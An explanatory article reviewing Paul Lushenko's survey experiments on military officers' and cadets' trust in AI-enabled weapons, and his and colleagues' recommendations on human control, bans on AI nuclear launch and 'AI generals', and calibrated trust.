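# Paul Lushenko's recommendations on human control and calibrated trust in military AI

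## Who Paul Lushenko is and what he means by trust and control

Paul Lushenko is a US Army officer and political scientist who studies what soldiers and civilians think of drones and of weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). He asks military officers how far they would trust imaginary AI-enabled weapons that he describes to them, and uses their answers to advise commanders and the US government. His advice covers which decisions in war should stay with people and what officers should know before they rely on a machine. Armed forces already face both questions. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), militaries increasingly use decision-support systems, software that analyses information and recommends what to do, and the United States has used AI-enabled ones in its war against Iran.

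Lushenko has served in the military for two decades, including in special operations, and has deployed to combat ten times, according to *Dr. Paul Lushenko*, his faculty page at George Washington University's Elliott School. He worked in intelligence, including a tour as senior intelligence officer of the joint special operations task force in Afghanistan, according to his author profile at The Conversation. He holds a doctorate in international relations from Cornell and has taught at the US Army War College, the Army's school for senior officers. His earlier research was on drones, and his books include *Drones and Global Order* (2022), which he co-edited, and *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* (2024). As of July 2026 he is a lieutenant colonel, chief strategist of Joint Interagency Task Force 401 and adjunct professor at the War College, according to *Paul Lushenko* (2026), his profile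 at War Room, the college's online journal. (The Potomac Officers Club's speaker biography, *Paul Lushenko*, still lists him as an assistant professor, his earlier title.) The task force works on defeating small drones and replaced an earlier office with the same purpose, according to a podcast by Lushenko and Spahr (2026). His recommendations on trust and control come from his academic work, and he presents them as his own views, not the Army's.

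### What he recommends

Four of the main recommendations appear in articles that Lushenko wrote alone:

- Militaries should test and experiment more with AI-enabled systems. He wrote this first in Lushenko (2023), *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, and again in Lushenko (2026), *AI, trust, and the war room*, where he singles out software for intelligence and logistics.
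- The services should revise professional military education, the schooling officers receive through their careers, so that it covers the merits and limits of AI, including in nuclear command (2023).
- Leaders should make clear which ways of fighting the new systems are meant to serve, and bring doctrine and policy into line with them. This advice appears in 2023, in Lushenko (2024), *Trust but verify*, and in 2026.
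- Officials should explain where US policy on autonomous weapons agrees with international law and where it departs from it (2023, 2024 and 2026).

Four more are joint. They come from Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a paper by five authors:

- Governments should ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even with a human overseeing it, and should ban or tightly restrict AI advice on nuclear strategy.
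- They should ban "AI generals", meaning systems that issue battlefield orders to human soldiers.
- Willing states should set common standards for validating military AI through a standing forum that can revise them, in place of a fixed treaty.
- States should define when civilian AI models, data centres and researchers become lawful military targets, and universities and companies should publish rules that keep civilian research apart from military work.

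The two kinds of advice rest on different evidence. Lushenko bases the advice in his own articles on what officers told him, while he and his co-authors base the joint paper's advice on how AI models behave. These models can fail in unfamiliar surroundings, change after deployment, and produce outputs that nobody can fully explain. The five authors do not base the ban on a survey of officers, which could not show that an AI system is too dangerous for nuclear command.

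### In, on and off the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons describe human involvement by the operator's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A loitering munition, such as the Lancet that Russia has used widely in Ukraine, is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. If the munition sends back a picture of a suspected rocket launcher and waits for an operator to approve the attack, the human is in the loop. If it starts the attack by itself while the operator watches and can call it off, the human is on the loop. If the operator does nothing more after launching it, the human is off the loop. A munition that can select and attack a target without further human action is a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS.

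Lushenko uses the terms for human control a little loosely. In 2026 he classified semi-autonomous drones as "on the loop" because humans supervise what the algorithms recommend. But his 2023 example of a semi-autonomous weapon was the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that can fly on autopilot while people make the targeting decisions. Stricter usage would put those people "in the loop". His example of a weapon with the human "off the loop" is the Air Force's "Loyal Wingman", a pilotless combat aircraft that can find, track and attack targets without human oversight.

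Simmons-Edler and colleagues doubt that regulation can be based on such labels, because the same loitering munition may wait for approval on one mission and attack by itself on the next. A program that advises a commander may also influence who is killed without firing a weapon. The researchers therefore propose a category called AI-LAWS, defined by two tests. First, the system must need machine learning to work, and so carry its risks, such as mistaking targets on unfamiliar ground. Second, the machine learning must contribute to targeting or to decisions on lethal force, with or without human oversight. Israel's Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar by simple tracking, is an early LAWS but fails the first test. Software that recommends targets to a commander passes both, even if a human gives every order, so it can be an AI-LAWS without being a LAWS in the ordinary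 sense.

### Two standards of human control, and a way around them

The loop terms describe where the human stands, but not how much involvement is enough. Campaigners and many states favour meaningful human control, which requires humans to keep real control over the use of force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues link this standard to humanitarian groups that want bans or strict rules that keep a human in the loop. The United States prefers appropriate human judgment, the standard set out in DoD Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under this policy, commanders and operators must be able to exercise suitable judgment over force but need not approve every attack, because the policy also relies on testing, training and sound design. Supporters of this standard point to fights too fast for human reactions and to swarms of drones that no person could follow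 one by one.

Meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment can lead to different conclusions about the same use of a loitering munition. On a strict reading of meaningful human control, an operator who sends the munition to hunt for hours over a wide area has given up too much control, since they cannot know what it will meet there. Under appropriate human judgment, the same operator may have done enough if the munition had passed its tests in similar conditions and they had good reason to expect only enemy vehicles.

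Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that nobody has defined what makes control "meaningful" when events move fast or many machines act together, or how much "judgment" is enough. They add that, under the American standard, vague assurances about a system's design can obscure who is responsible for a mistake. They want governments to back whichever principle they adopt with performance benchmarks, trials in unfamiliar conditions, and monitoring after deployment. Yet they use the disputed phrase themselves when they conclude their case against AI generals by demanding that command decisions stay under meaningful human control.

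In his 2026 article, Lushenko sets this dispute aside and studies trust, which a survey can measure. He observes that writers often use the two terms interchangeably, that it is unclear how to measure either one in decision-making, and that there is little international consensus on them. He calls this a "conceptual and empirical morass" and quotes the British Ministry of Defence, which combines the ideas in one phrase: "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". Studying trust is a sensible choice for an experiment, but it is less useful to a government that has to write a rule on control, because an officer's willingness to use a weapon does not show that its operator had enough control over it.

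### Trust, support and calibrated trust

Lushenko grants that people also dispute the meaning of "trust", and he borrows a working definition from behavioural economics. The 2026 article defines trusting a technology as deciding to use it because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected. This definition takes in expected performance and the user's exposure if the technology fails, but not whether a machine has any right to make the decision. In 2023 he had defined trust as a belief. His measurements are closer to that earlier definition, because officers read a description and rate their trust from one to five without having to use anything.

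Supporting a system's adoption is different from trusting it. An officer may want the Army to buy a weapon because a rival is buying it, and still doubt that it will work. Lushenko asked about trust and support separately in his 2023 survey and found that the two could differ. He calls this a "trust paradox", a term he takes from other scholars, and partly blames military culture for it. In a 2024 podcast with the philosophers Rob Sparrow and Adam Henschke (*AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*), he said that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they do not trust, because the top brass describe the technology as game-changing. Support may get a system bought, but as Lushenko noted in 2024, a weapon can underdeliver when its users distrust it, for instance because they take longer to approve targets.

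An officer can trust a system, and support buying it, and be wrong about it. In the same podcast, Henschke distinguished people's trust in a system from its trustworthiness, and said that a system may deserve more trust than people give it or far less. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system actually performs. Suppose a program identifies vehicles correctly nineteen times in twenty in European forest, where its makers trained it, but only twelve times in twenty in desert. An officer with calibrated trust will rely on it in the forest and check every answer in the desert. An officer who knows these figures but accepts the desert answers just as readily shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. An officer who ignores the program even in the forest shows the opposite fault, algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues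 tested for both among cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. In *Trust by Design?*, Marijan calls calibrated trust essential for military AI because too much trust leads to over-reliance.

A system's good record can make it harder to calibrate trust in it. According to *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article, people often trust the output of a generally reliable model even when they know it sometimes fails, and a system that fails more often may be safer because its users keep watching it. An officer may therefore know roughly how accurate a program is on average and still miss an error when it occurs.

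In the 2026 article Lushenko gives "calibrated trust" as another name for trust as he defines it. That stretches the term. His definition contains only an expectation, while calibration in the usual sense requires someone to compare the expectation with real performance. His survey goes part of the way. Officers who read that an imaginary system was more precise trusted it more, so their trust does respond to performance as the survey describes it. But an imaginary system has no record, and without a record nobody can tell whether a given level of trust is too high or too low. (He also writes that officers' trust depends on a "tightly calibrated set" of considerations, where the word seems to mean only finely balanced.)

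Lushenko warns that trust in AI may be a "false positive" that amounts to over-reliance, and that officers may trust a system because they see others doing so or because their leaders expect it. Yet several of his recommendations aim to raise trust. He argues, for example, that doctrine and policy that match officers' attitudes are likely to increase it. More trust is a gain only where the system deserves it, so his other recommendations depend on his call for more testing.

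### Four kinds of AI-enabled warfare

Lushenko sorts military uses of AI by whether the AI works on tactical or strategic decisions and whether humans or machines have oversight. Combining these distinctions gives the four kinds of warfare he set out in 2023.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions (fighting on the battlefield) | Centaur: people control machines, for example to destroy an enemy's arms cache | Minotaur: machines control people, such as foot patrols, warships or formations of jets |
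| Strategic decisions (the aims and overall conduct of a war) | Mosaic: algorithms forecast threats, compare strategies and plan supply, under human supervision | Singleton: AI has wide latitude to shape the course of the war |

The names for the tactical kinds come from Greek myth. The analyst Paul Scharre used the centaur, which has a human head and torso on a horse's body, as an image of people directing machines. The minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, stands for machines directing people. Sparrow and Henschke proposed it in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* (2023), where they predicted that AI would direct the activities of many human beings.

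The scheme is useful for a survey because each kind of warfare can become a short scenario, but its categories are broad. Machine oversight of tactical decisions covers both a Loyal Wingman aircraft that attacks a target with no human involved and a program that sends a patrol down a particular road. An officer could easily accept a machine that kills but refuse one that commands soldiers, or the reverse. Not everyone who uses the term "minotaur" places it on the battlefield, either. Henschke said in the podcast that the decisions he and Sparrow had in mind were more likely to be strategic.

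The meaning of "AI general" changes between Lushenko's publications. In 2023 he used it as another name for singleton warfare, in which a machine runs strategy. In the joint paper of 2025, an AI general is a system that gives orders to soldiers in the field, and the five authors connect it with minotaur warfare. The ban they propose would therefore apply to the kind of warfare that officers in Lushenko's 2023 survey supported most.

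## Finding out what officers trust, and why

Lushenko found officers' support for minotaur warfare in one of two experiments he ran in October 2023. He surveyed officers studying at the Army's war college in Pennsylvania and the Navy's in Rhode Island. The services will draw future generals and admirals from these colleges' students. In the simpler experiment, officers read about one kind of AI-enabled warfare and rated how much they trusted and supported it. In the other, they rated a series of imaginary systems that differed in nine ways.

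### Four kinds of warfare and a baseline

In the simpler experiment, Lushenko (2023) randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups each read a scenario about a different kind of warfare: centaur, minotaur, mosaic or singleton. The fifth, a baseline group, read a scenario that did not specify whether the AI served tactical or strategic decisions, or whether people or machines oversaw it. The officers then rated their trust and support from one to five. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) published the results that November as *AI and the future of warfare*, using the line about officers approving technologies they do not trust as the subheading.

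Officers had the least trust in and support for singleton warfare, in which a machine runs strategy. Trust was 18.8 percent lower than in the baseline group, and support was 18.3 percent lower. Trust in mosaic warfare, in which people supervise the strategic AI, was 10.5 percent lower than in the baseline group. Both drops in average trust were statistically significant, but when Lushenko estimated how each scenario changed the probability of trust, only the singleton result was significant. He concludes from the contrast that officers "consistently prefer human control".

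That conclusion fits strategy better than the battlefield. Officers gave the most support to minotaur warfare, in which machines direct people in combat. If they wanted human control everywhere, they should have preferred centaur warfare, in which people direct the machines. The mosaic result also fits the conclusion poorly, since officers who read that humans would supervise the AI trusted it less than officers who read nothing about oversight. But they also read that the AI would work on strategy, which may have worried them more than the supervision reassured them. Lushenko sees the pattern as agreement with the scholar Kenneth Payne, who argued that "warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists". On that view, officers care about which decisions a machine takes at least as much as about who oversees it.

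Officers supported minotaur warfare more than the other three kinds, but the size of its lead is less clear. Lushenko reports that support changed by "around 6.5 percent" from the baseline, an unspecified AI technology, but does not state in the text whether it rose or fell. If it fell, it fell less than support for the other three kinds. Only a rise would mean that machine oversight made the technology more attractive to officers.

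He then asks whether officers might support giving nuclear command to a tactical AI they do not trust, an outcome he calls puzzling and says needs far more testing. The scenarios varied the level of decision and the type of oversight but not the weapon, so an officer who accepted a machine's directions for a patrol gave no opinion on nuclear release.

### Support without trust

Lushenko is one of the "some scholars" to whom his 2023 article credits the term "trust paradox". He co-wrote *Exploring the artificial intelligence “trust paradox”* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023), which presented 1,008 US citizens with hypothetical uses of AI in cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. Support for these uses exceeded trust in the technology, most clearly for police surveillance. In a second experiment, the researchers traced support to fear of missing out,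 hope that later versions would be more trustworthy, and beliefs that the benefits outweighed the risks and that AI would increase efficiency.

Among the officers, the gap appeared mainly for minotaur warfare, which they supported significantly more than they trusted. Lushenko offers two explanations. Officers may expect the technology to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, which senior leaders regard as the key to beating a strong enemy. They may also feel obliged to accept a form of warfare that they dislike. The second explanation is more troubling for a military, but we can't tell from the ratings whether officers felt obliged or judged that an unreliable weapon is better than none. "Paradox" is a strong word for that judgment, because a commander can doubt an unproven jammer and still send it out when enemy drones are already overhead, without being inconsistent.

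Fear of missing out explains the gap between support and trust less well among officers than among the public. Officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI compelled the United States to follow tended to trust the technology more, and a belief that raises both trust and support does little to explain why the two differ. Officers who thought the United States had a moral obligation to use such technologies abroad also trusted them more, while more highly educated officers trusted them less. Lushenko did not assign beliefs or schooling at random, so other differences between the officers may account for these links. If education does lower trust, a military should not expect that teaching its officers more about AI will make them more willing to use it.

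### Rating systems with nine features

The second experiment was a conjoint experiment, a survey that varies several features of a described item at random to measure how much each one changes people's answers. Officers imagined the US Army using a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an enemy of similar strength. Each officer then rated nine versions of the technology for trust, from one ("strong distrust") to five ("strong trust"). Lushenko varied these features:

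- where the system operated (on the ground, in the air or in space);
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection;
- its precision;
- its autonomy;
- the number of civilian casualties;
- the number of friendly soldiers it saved;
- its contribution to the mission;
- its regulation (none, US or international);
- which other country had adopted it.

Lushenko took the levels of precision and autonomy from Kreps and colleagues' survey of the public. They had defined maximum precision as being correct 99 percent of the time, substantial precision as 90 percent and moderate precision as 85 percent. Full autonomy meant no human in the loop, and manual operation meant no autonomy. Under "mixed-initiative" autonomy, control could switch between human and machine.

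The survey produced nearly 100 high-quality responses and more than 800 ratings. To check consistency, Lushenko showed officers the same scenario before and after the main task, and their answers agreed 87 percent of the time. He converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where .5 is neutral. Multiplying by four and adding one converts a value back to the five-point scale.

Officers gave fully autonomous systems a mean trust rating of .59, or 3.36 out of five. Mixed-initiative systems had the highest mean, .68, or 3.72. That gap of .36 of a point is about what would result if 36 in every 100 officers lowered their answer by one step. Manually operated systems fell between the two and differed significantly from both. Officers therefore trusted a system that shared control with a person more than one that a person ran alone, so trust did not simply rise with the amount of human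 control. Mixed-initiative control also differs from having a human in the loop, because a system that can switch to machine control need not wait for someone to approve each attack.

Lushenko stresses that officers were sceptical, and several wrote that they would never fully trust AI or would not trust it without human oversight. Yet average trust was above the midpoint of the scale even for fully autonomous systems. It was below the midpoint for systems with the most civilian casualties, at .47, or 2.88 out of five.

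He also estimated how much the average rating changed when one feature changed and the others varied at random. He calls these effects changes in the "probability" of trust, but because the officers gave ratings, the effects are easier to understand as changes in the average rating.

| Change in the described system | Effect on the 0-to-1 scale | Effect in points out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +.11 | +.44 |
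| International regulation instead of none | +.09 to +.10 | +.36 to +.40 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +.07 | +.28 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +.04 to +.05 | +.16 to +.20 |
| Full instead of mixed-initiative autonomy | −.09 | −.36 |
| Most civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −.31 | −1.24 |

Suppose a strike drone with moderate precision, mixed-initiative control and no regulation has an average trust rating of .60 (an invented figure), or 3.4 out of five. Maximum precision adds .11 and international regulation about .10, which raises the rating to .81, or 4.24. Full autonomy lowers it by .09 to .72, or 3.88. If the drone also causes the highest number of civilian casualties in the survey, the rating drops by another .31, more than precision and regulation together added, to .41, or 2.64.

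This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because each effect is an average over many combinations and one feature can change the effect of another. When Lushenko combined full autonomy with strikes, the effect was −.12, compared with −.09 for full autonomy across all purposes. The sum above is therefore probably too high for the autonomous strike drone. Casualties also interacted with success, as officers marked down systems that killed more than 20 to 22 civilians no matter how much those systems helped the mission.

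Two of the nine features made no clear difference. Officers trusted ground, air and space systems about equally, and on average it did not matter which other country used the technology. Some officers wrote that they felt less confident when China had the same system, since China might also have found a way to counter it.

### What the officers were rating

The size of the casualty effect raises a doubt about what the ratings measure. Lushenko's definition of trust concerns whether a system will perform as expected, but a system can do so and still kill many civilians. One officer said that trust depended on the ratio of civilian casualties to soldiers saved, and would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. This officer was judging whether a result is acceptable rather than predicting whether a machine will work, and the ratings seem to mix the two. They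 may still be useful to a government, since officers will hesitate over weapons they find wrong as well as weapons they find unreliable. The remedies differ, though, because better engineering can make a machine more reliable but cannot settle how many civilian deaths an officer should accept.

Lushenko also concludes that the officers expect friendly losses of at least 20 to 22 soldiers, and that this contradicts scholars who argue that remote weapons have made war "post-heroic", or free of risk to the side that uses them. The inference is weak because he varied how many soldiers the system saved, not how many died using it, and a preference for saving more soldiers is compatible with either view.

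Officers trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones but did not clearly prefer international rules to American ones, which is a narrower finding than the one Lushenko emphasises. Mean trust was .67 under international regulation and .66 under US regulation, and the difference was not statistically significant. One officer wrote that international oversight was important even though they trusted US regulation. Lushenko suggests that trust could rise if leaders explained how US policy relates to international law, but he did not test this, because no officer received such an explanation. Describing a system as regulated may reassure people in a way that a candid account of how US policy differs from international law would not.

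The sample limits how widely all these results apply. In his January 2024 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko calls it a convenience sample that does not represent the US military as a whole, the Army or the Navy. The 800 ratings make the estimates for these officers more precise, but they still come from fewer than 100 people at two schools. Lushenko argues that the officers offer a hard test because they are older and may be inclined to distrust AI. But if they are more distrustful than other personnel, their average trust is a poor guide to the rest of the force.

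### From the battlefield to the war room

The 2024 and 2026 articles almost certainly report the same experiment, because the month, the two colleges, the nine features and several of the officers' comments are identical. The later article therefore adds analysis but not a second sample. In 2024 Lushenko wrote about trust in partnering with machines "on the battlefield", but in 2026 he presented the officers' answers as evidence on AI for strategic-level decisions and on attitudes during crisis escalation.

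The scenario suits the 2024 description better. Officers are asked about a technology that US Army forces use in a war that has already begun. They did not have to imagine advising a president on whether to fight, or weighing a program's forecast of how an enemy would respond to a threat. Some features, such as the platform and the number of soldiers saved, describe combat equipment more naturally than planning software.

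Lushenko anticipates the objection, arguing that attitudes are probably "scalable" across tactics, campaign planning and strategy. He reasons that senior officers have to connect tactical operations with strategic aims, so they may apply a common set of considerations at every level. He cites research by Miron and colleagues on senior British officers, who drew on a defined and largely similar set of factors at all three levels. He adds that researchers who disagree can repeat the survey with scenarios explicitly about deterrence or ending a war.

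Lushenko's reply is plausible about which considerations affect trust, since an officer may well care about precision and civilian deaths in both tactical and strategic settings. It is much less convincing about how much each consideration matters. In his own simpler experiment, officers supported machine oversight of tactical decisions far more than machine oversight of strategy, and he cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. A planner could reasonably use the conjoint results to choose which features of a strategic decision aid to test first, but not to predict that full autonomy would lower trust in such an aid by .09.

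He acknowledges other limits. The survey captured attitudes at one moment, so it cannot show how trust changes as a technology matures or fails. Some combinations in the survey were unrealistic, such as a communications relay that causes civilian casualties. Officers also answered without the anxiety and sleep loss of a real crisis. He leaves open how far the results apply to other countries' militaries.

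### The cadets

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at American universities to become officers. Nearly 500 cadets gave more than 4,000 ratings. He reported through the Modern War Institute that the cadets trusted AI-enabled systems more than the senior officers did. The cadets were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed the most to the mission.

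Lushenko rejects misplaced optimism as the explanation, and the study's design gives him some support. The cadets read how precise each system was, so those who accepted a less accurate one knowingly took a higher risk of hitting the wrong target in return for success. This differs from automation bias, so a commander would have to address it differently, by teaching cadets what harm the errors do and which of them the law forbids. The comparison cannot show whether generation explains the difference between the cadets and the war-college officers, because the cadets were younger and also had far less experience of command. Their answers may change as they gain it.

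*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which Lushenko wrote with Sparrow, disputes the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. In the podcast he and colleagues recorded that year, Lushenko said their research had found that cadets could be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trusted AI used for strategic decisions. Sparrow cautioned against deferring to people who have grown up with digital technology. He said familiarity may bring understanding, but may also make people stop noticing dangers that their elders were right to fear.

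### What a test of calibration would measure

These surveys described imaginary systems, so none of them can show whether officers trust AI the right amount. A trust rating of .68 does not mean that an officer expects a system to succeed 68 percent of the time, and there is no agreed way to convert trust ratings into expected success rates. For example, between moderate and maximum precision, the described error rate falls from 15 in 100 to 1 in 100, while trust rises by less than half a point out of five. That increase could be too small, or it could be sensible if officers doubt that the stated error rate would hold in combat.

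To test calibration, researchers would need a working or simulated system whose success rate they know. They would record how well users expect it to perform, and then whether users accept its correct answers and catch its wrong ones. Suppose a program labels 100 vehicles and gets 90 right. An officer who accepts every label has relied on it too much in ten cases, and one who rejects 30 of the 90 correct labels has relied on it too little. Both might still rate their trust in the program as four out of five. The researchers would then move the program to unfamiliar terrain, where it makes more mistakes, to see whether the officers rely on it less.

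Kahn and colleagues came closer to such a test in their West Point experiment, which involved 236 cadets and 702 young civilians. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer. On a general questionnaire about trust in AI, the cadets averaged .61 and the civilians .59 on a 0-to-1 scale. A military that relied on the questionnaire alone would have missed a much larger difference in behaviour. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. Beliefs about AI did not predict who would make this mistake.

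Even this experiment did not let participants learn from an adviser's record. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is generally sensible. But the researchers varied that description regardless of whether the advice was right, so it could not help the cadets tell good advice from bad.

US Army researchers have tried to track how soldiers' trust changes as they gain experience with the weapons themselves. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work with 114 soldiers who saw or used armed drones and four-legged robots in exercises, simulations and live-fire trials. In several of these events, soldiers answered questions about trust before training, after training and after using the equipment. For one trial, the researchers split 18 soldiers into three groups whose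 drones performed with different levels of success, which makes it possible to check whether trust depends on performance. The trial ended when all three drones had broken. After analysing the answers from three events, the researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, perhaps because some items were confusing or asked two things at once.

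## Keeping humans in control and preparing them for it

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, including Lushenko, would not let AI launch nuclear weapons or command soldiers, however much officers came to trust it. For most other military decisions, they want evidence that a system works. In his own articles, Lushenko adds a plan for educating the officers who will use such systems.

### Nuclear launch and command over soldiers

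The ban on AI launch decisions would be binding and apply "regardless of human oversight", so a government could not comply by giving an officer the power to cancel the AI's decision. The five authors fear that a model will mistake a harmless signal for an attack, that its behaviour will drift after deployment, or that an enemy will feed it deceptive data. The same faults would do damage in a supply program, but somebody would usually have time to notice and correct them. Some strategists argue that handing part of nuclear command to AI would strengthen deterrence, a view the authors call "extremely dangerous".

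The United States committed itself in its 2022 National Defense Strategy to keeping a human in the loop for any nuclear launch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the strategy does not mention AI that only gives advice. That gap is serious because a president could make the final decision with little information beyond what a program supplied. The program might report an incoming attack with 97 percent certainty, recommend one of three responses and leave the president six minutes to choose. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would therefore ban AI advice on nuclear strategy or restrict it tightly, though they do not specify the restrictions. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether early-warning software that uses machine learning counts as AI advice. In 2025 Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico, in remarks that Futurism reported, that the Pentagon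 seemed to have no standing guidance on AI in nuclear command.

Their case against "AI generals" concerns both the machines and the people who would obey them. Language models and similar systems produce false information, can be manipulated and sound more confident than they should, while people tend to over-trust a system that sounds fluent and authoritative. Soldiers' duty to obey makes this worse. The five authors expect AI command to suppress dissent and make it less clear who is responsible for decisions. In the podcast that Lushenko and colleagues recorded in 2024, Sparrow imagined a soldier at a checkpoint who, when asked why they are there, answers that a computer sent them. Sparrow added that a computer cannot stand trial for war crimes or explain a death to a grieving family.

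The ban is narrower than its label suggests. It covers systems that issue commands to human soldiers, so an AI could still draft a plan for a human commander to sign. If the commander signs forty plans a day without reading them, the soldiers are in effect taking orders from a machine. A military could watch for this by recording how often commanders change or reject what the software proposes. The ban also doesn't cover machines that command other machines, such as a program directing a swarm of drones.

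### Why they reject a fixed rule for other decisions

Campaigners have proposed requiring human approval for every attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would not require this for lower-level decisions, partly because one weapon can switch between waiting for approval and attacking by itself. They also doubt that approval fixes the underlying faults, because people who are formally in the loop often defer to flawed recommendations, especially when they are short of time or unsure whether they have the authority to intervene. They want states to agree on what counts as sufficient oversight and to judge it by how systems perform in tests. If over-trust is the danger, those tests have to include the people who will use the software.

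Manual control can make an accident more likely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and a pilot who corrects it by hand is more likely to crash. The pilot still watches and remains responsible. Kahn concludes that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security unless militaries also attend to training, testing and system design. The example suits a narrow task that engineers can test thousands of times, but choosing whom to attack in a city is much less repeatable.

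### Speed and civilian lives

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, thinks even supervision will be too slow. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that any military that keeps humans in or on the loop in the opening battles of a future war will lose. Millions of software agents and drones would act faster than any staff could follow, and a side that paused for a human would see its forces destroyed. Commanders would set out their intent beforehand in a statement tens of thousands of pages long, which the machines would then carry out. Lacey notes that AI tools already helped the United States plan and execute over 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

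The prediction depends on AI that matches people at every cognitive task, or on a version specialised for war, and Lacey admits that such systems may collapse when they meet something outside their training. A force that had given up the ability to intervene could not then correct the failure. Lacey also agrees with part of Lushenko's position. Because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before, Lacey would leave the decision to start a war with humans, while letting systems defend themselves without permission. The proposed ban on AI generals would not affect most of the fighting in this scenario, which is between machines. The scenario conflicts mainly with any rule that a person must approve each attack, which the five authors also reject.

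In his 2026 article, Lushenko cites other advocates of autonomy, Hammes and Riesen, who argue that militaries have a duty to use AI to reduce civilian casualties. People do make lethal mistakes that machines might prevent. Kahn and colleagues write that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress.

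Whether AI spares civilians overall depends on what a military would have done without it. Sparrow observed in the podcast that precise drones look humane compared with saturation bombing, but less so if the military would otherwise have left a target near civilians alone. The number of targets matters too. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds fifty a day. To use invented error rates, suppose the human process gets one target in ten wrong and the machine one in fifty. Over a year, the people make 10 mistakes and the machine makes 365. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, worries even about the correct targets, because armies have often held back from lawful attacks for lack of capacity. The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky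 says, but it suggests that a system's error rate alone is a poor measure of the harm it does.

### Does the human only ratify?

The opposite complaint is that human approval may be empty. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe how an operator can go from making decisions to supervising the system while keeping full formal authority. The software ranks, filters and frames the information before the operator sees it, and the pace leaves little time to look further. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli program that recommended people as targets in Gaza. Lacey repeats reports that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on this point was probably wrong, and attribute the results to the confidence level that Israeli commanders chose to accept.

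An experiment on 2,015 Israeli military personnel found no sign of blind deference to AI. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information eliminated this difference.

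These results count against the claim that soldiers prefer a machine's recommendations to a person's, but they do not show that participants examined the recommendations properly. If participants had approved 90 percent of strikes recommended by humans and 80 percent of those recommended by the machine (again, invented figures), they would have shown algorithm aversion but could still have approved most strikes with little scrutiny. The finding about detail is not entirely reassuring either, since an explanation can persuade people to approve a bad target as well as a good one.

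### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues' aircraft-identification experiment at West Point separates good advice from bad. In May 2025 the researchers invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to take part, and 236 completed the survey. The civilian participants, all aged 25 or under with some university education, came from a nine-country survey that two of the researchers ran in 2022. Participants told the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten images, and in most rounds they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst.

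The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of 516 trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent of 1,592. These rates understate how often wrong advice misled participants because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

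Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. They infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. These rates deserve less weight because the count of "rejections" seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer was already right and the AI merely agreed. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 percent of rounds overall, which makes about 520 trials, almost exactly the number in the results. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

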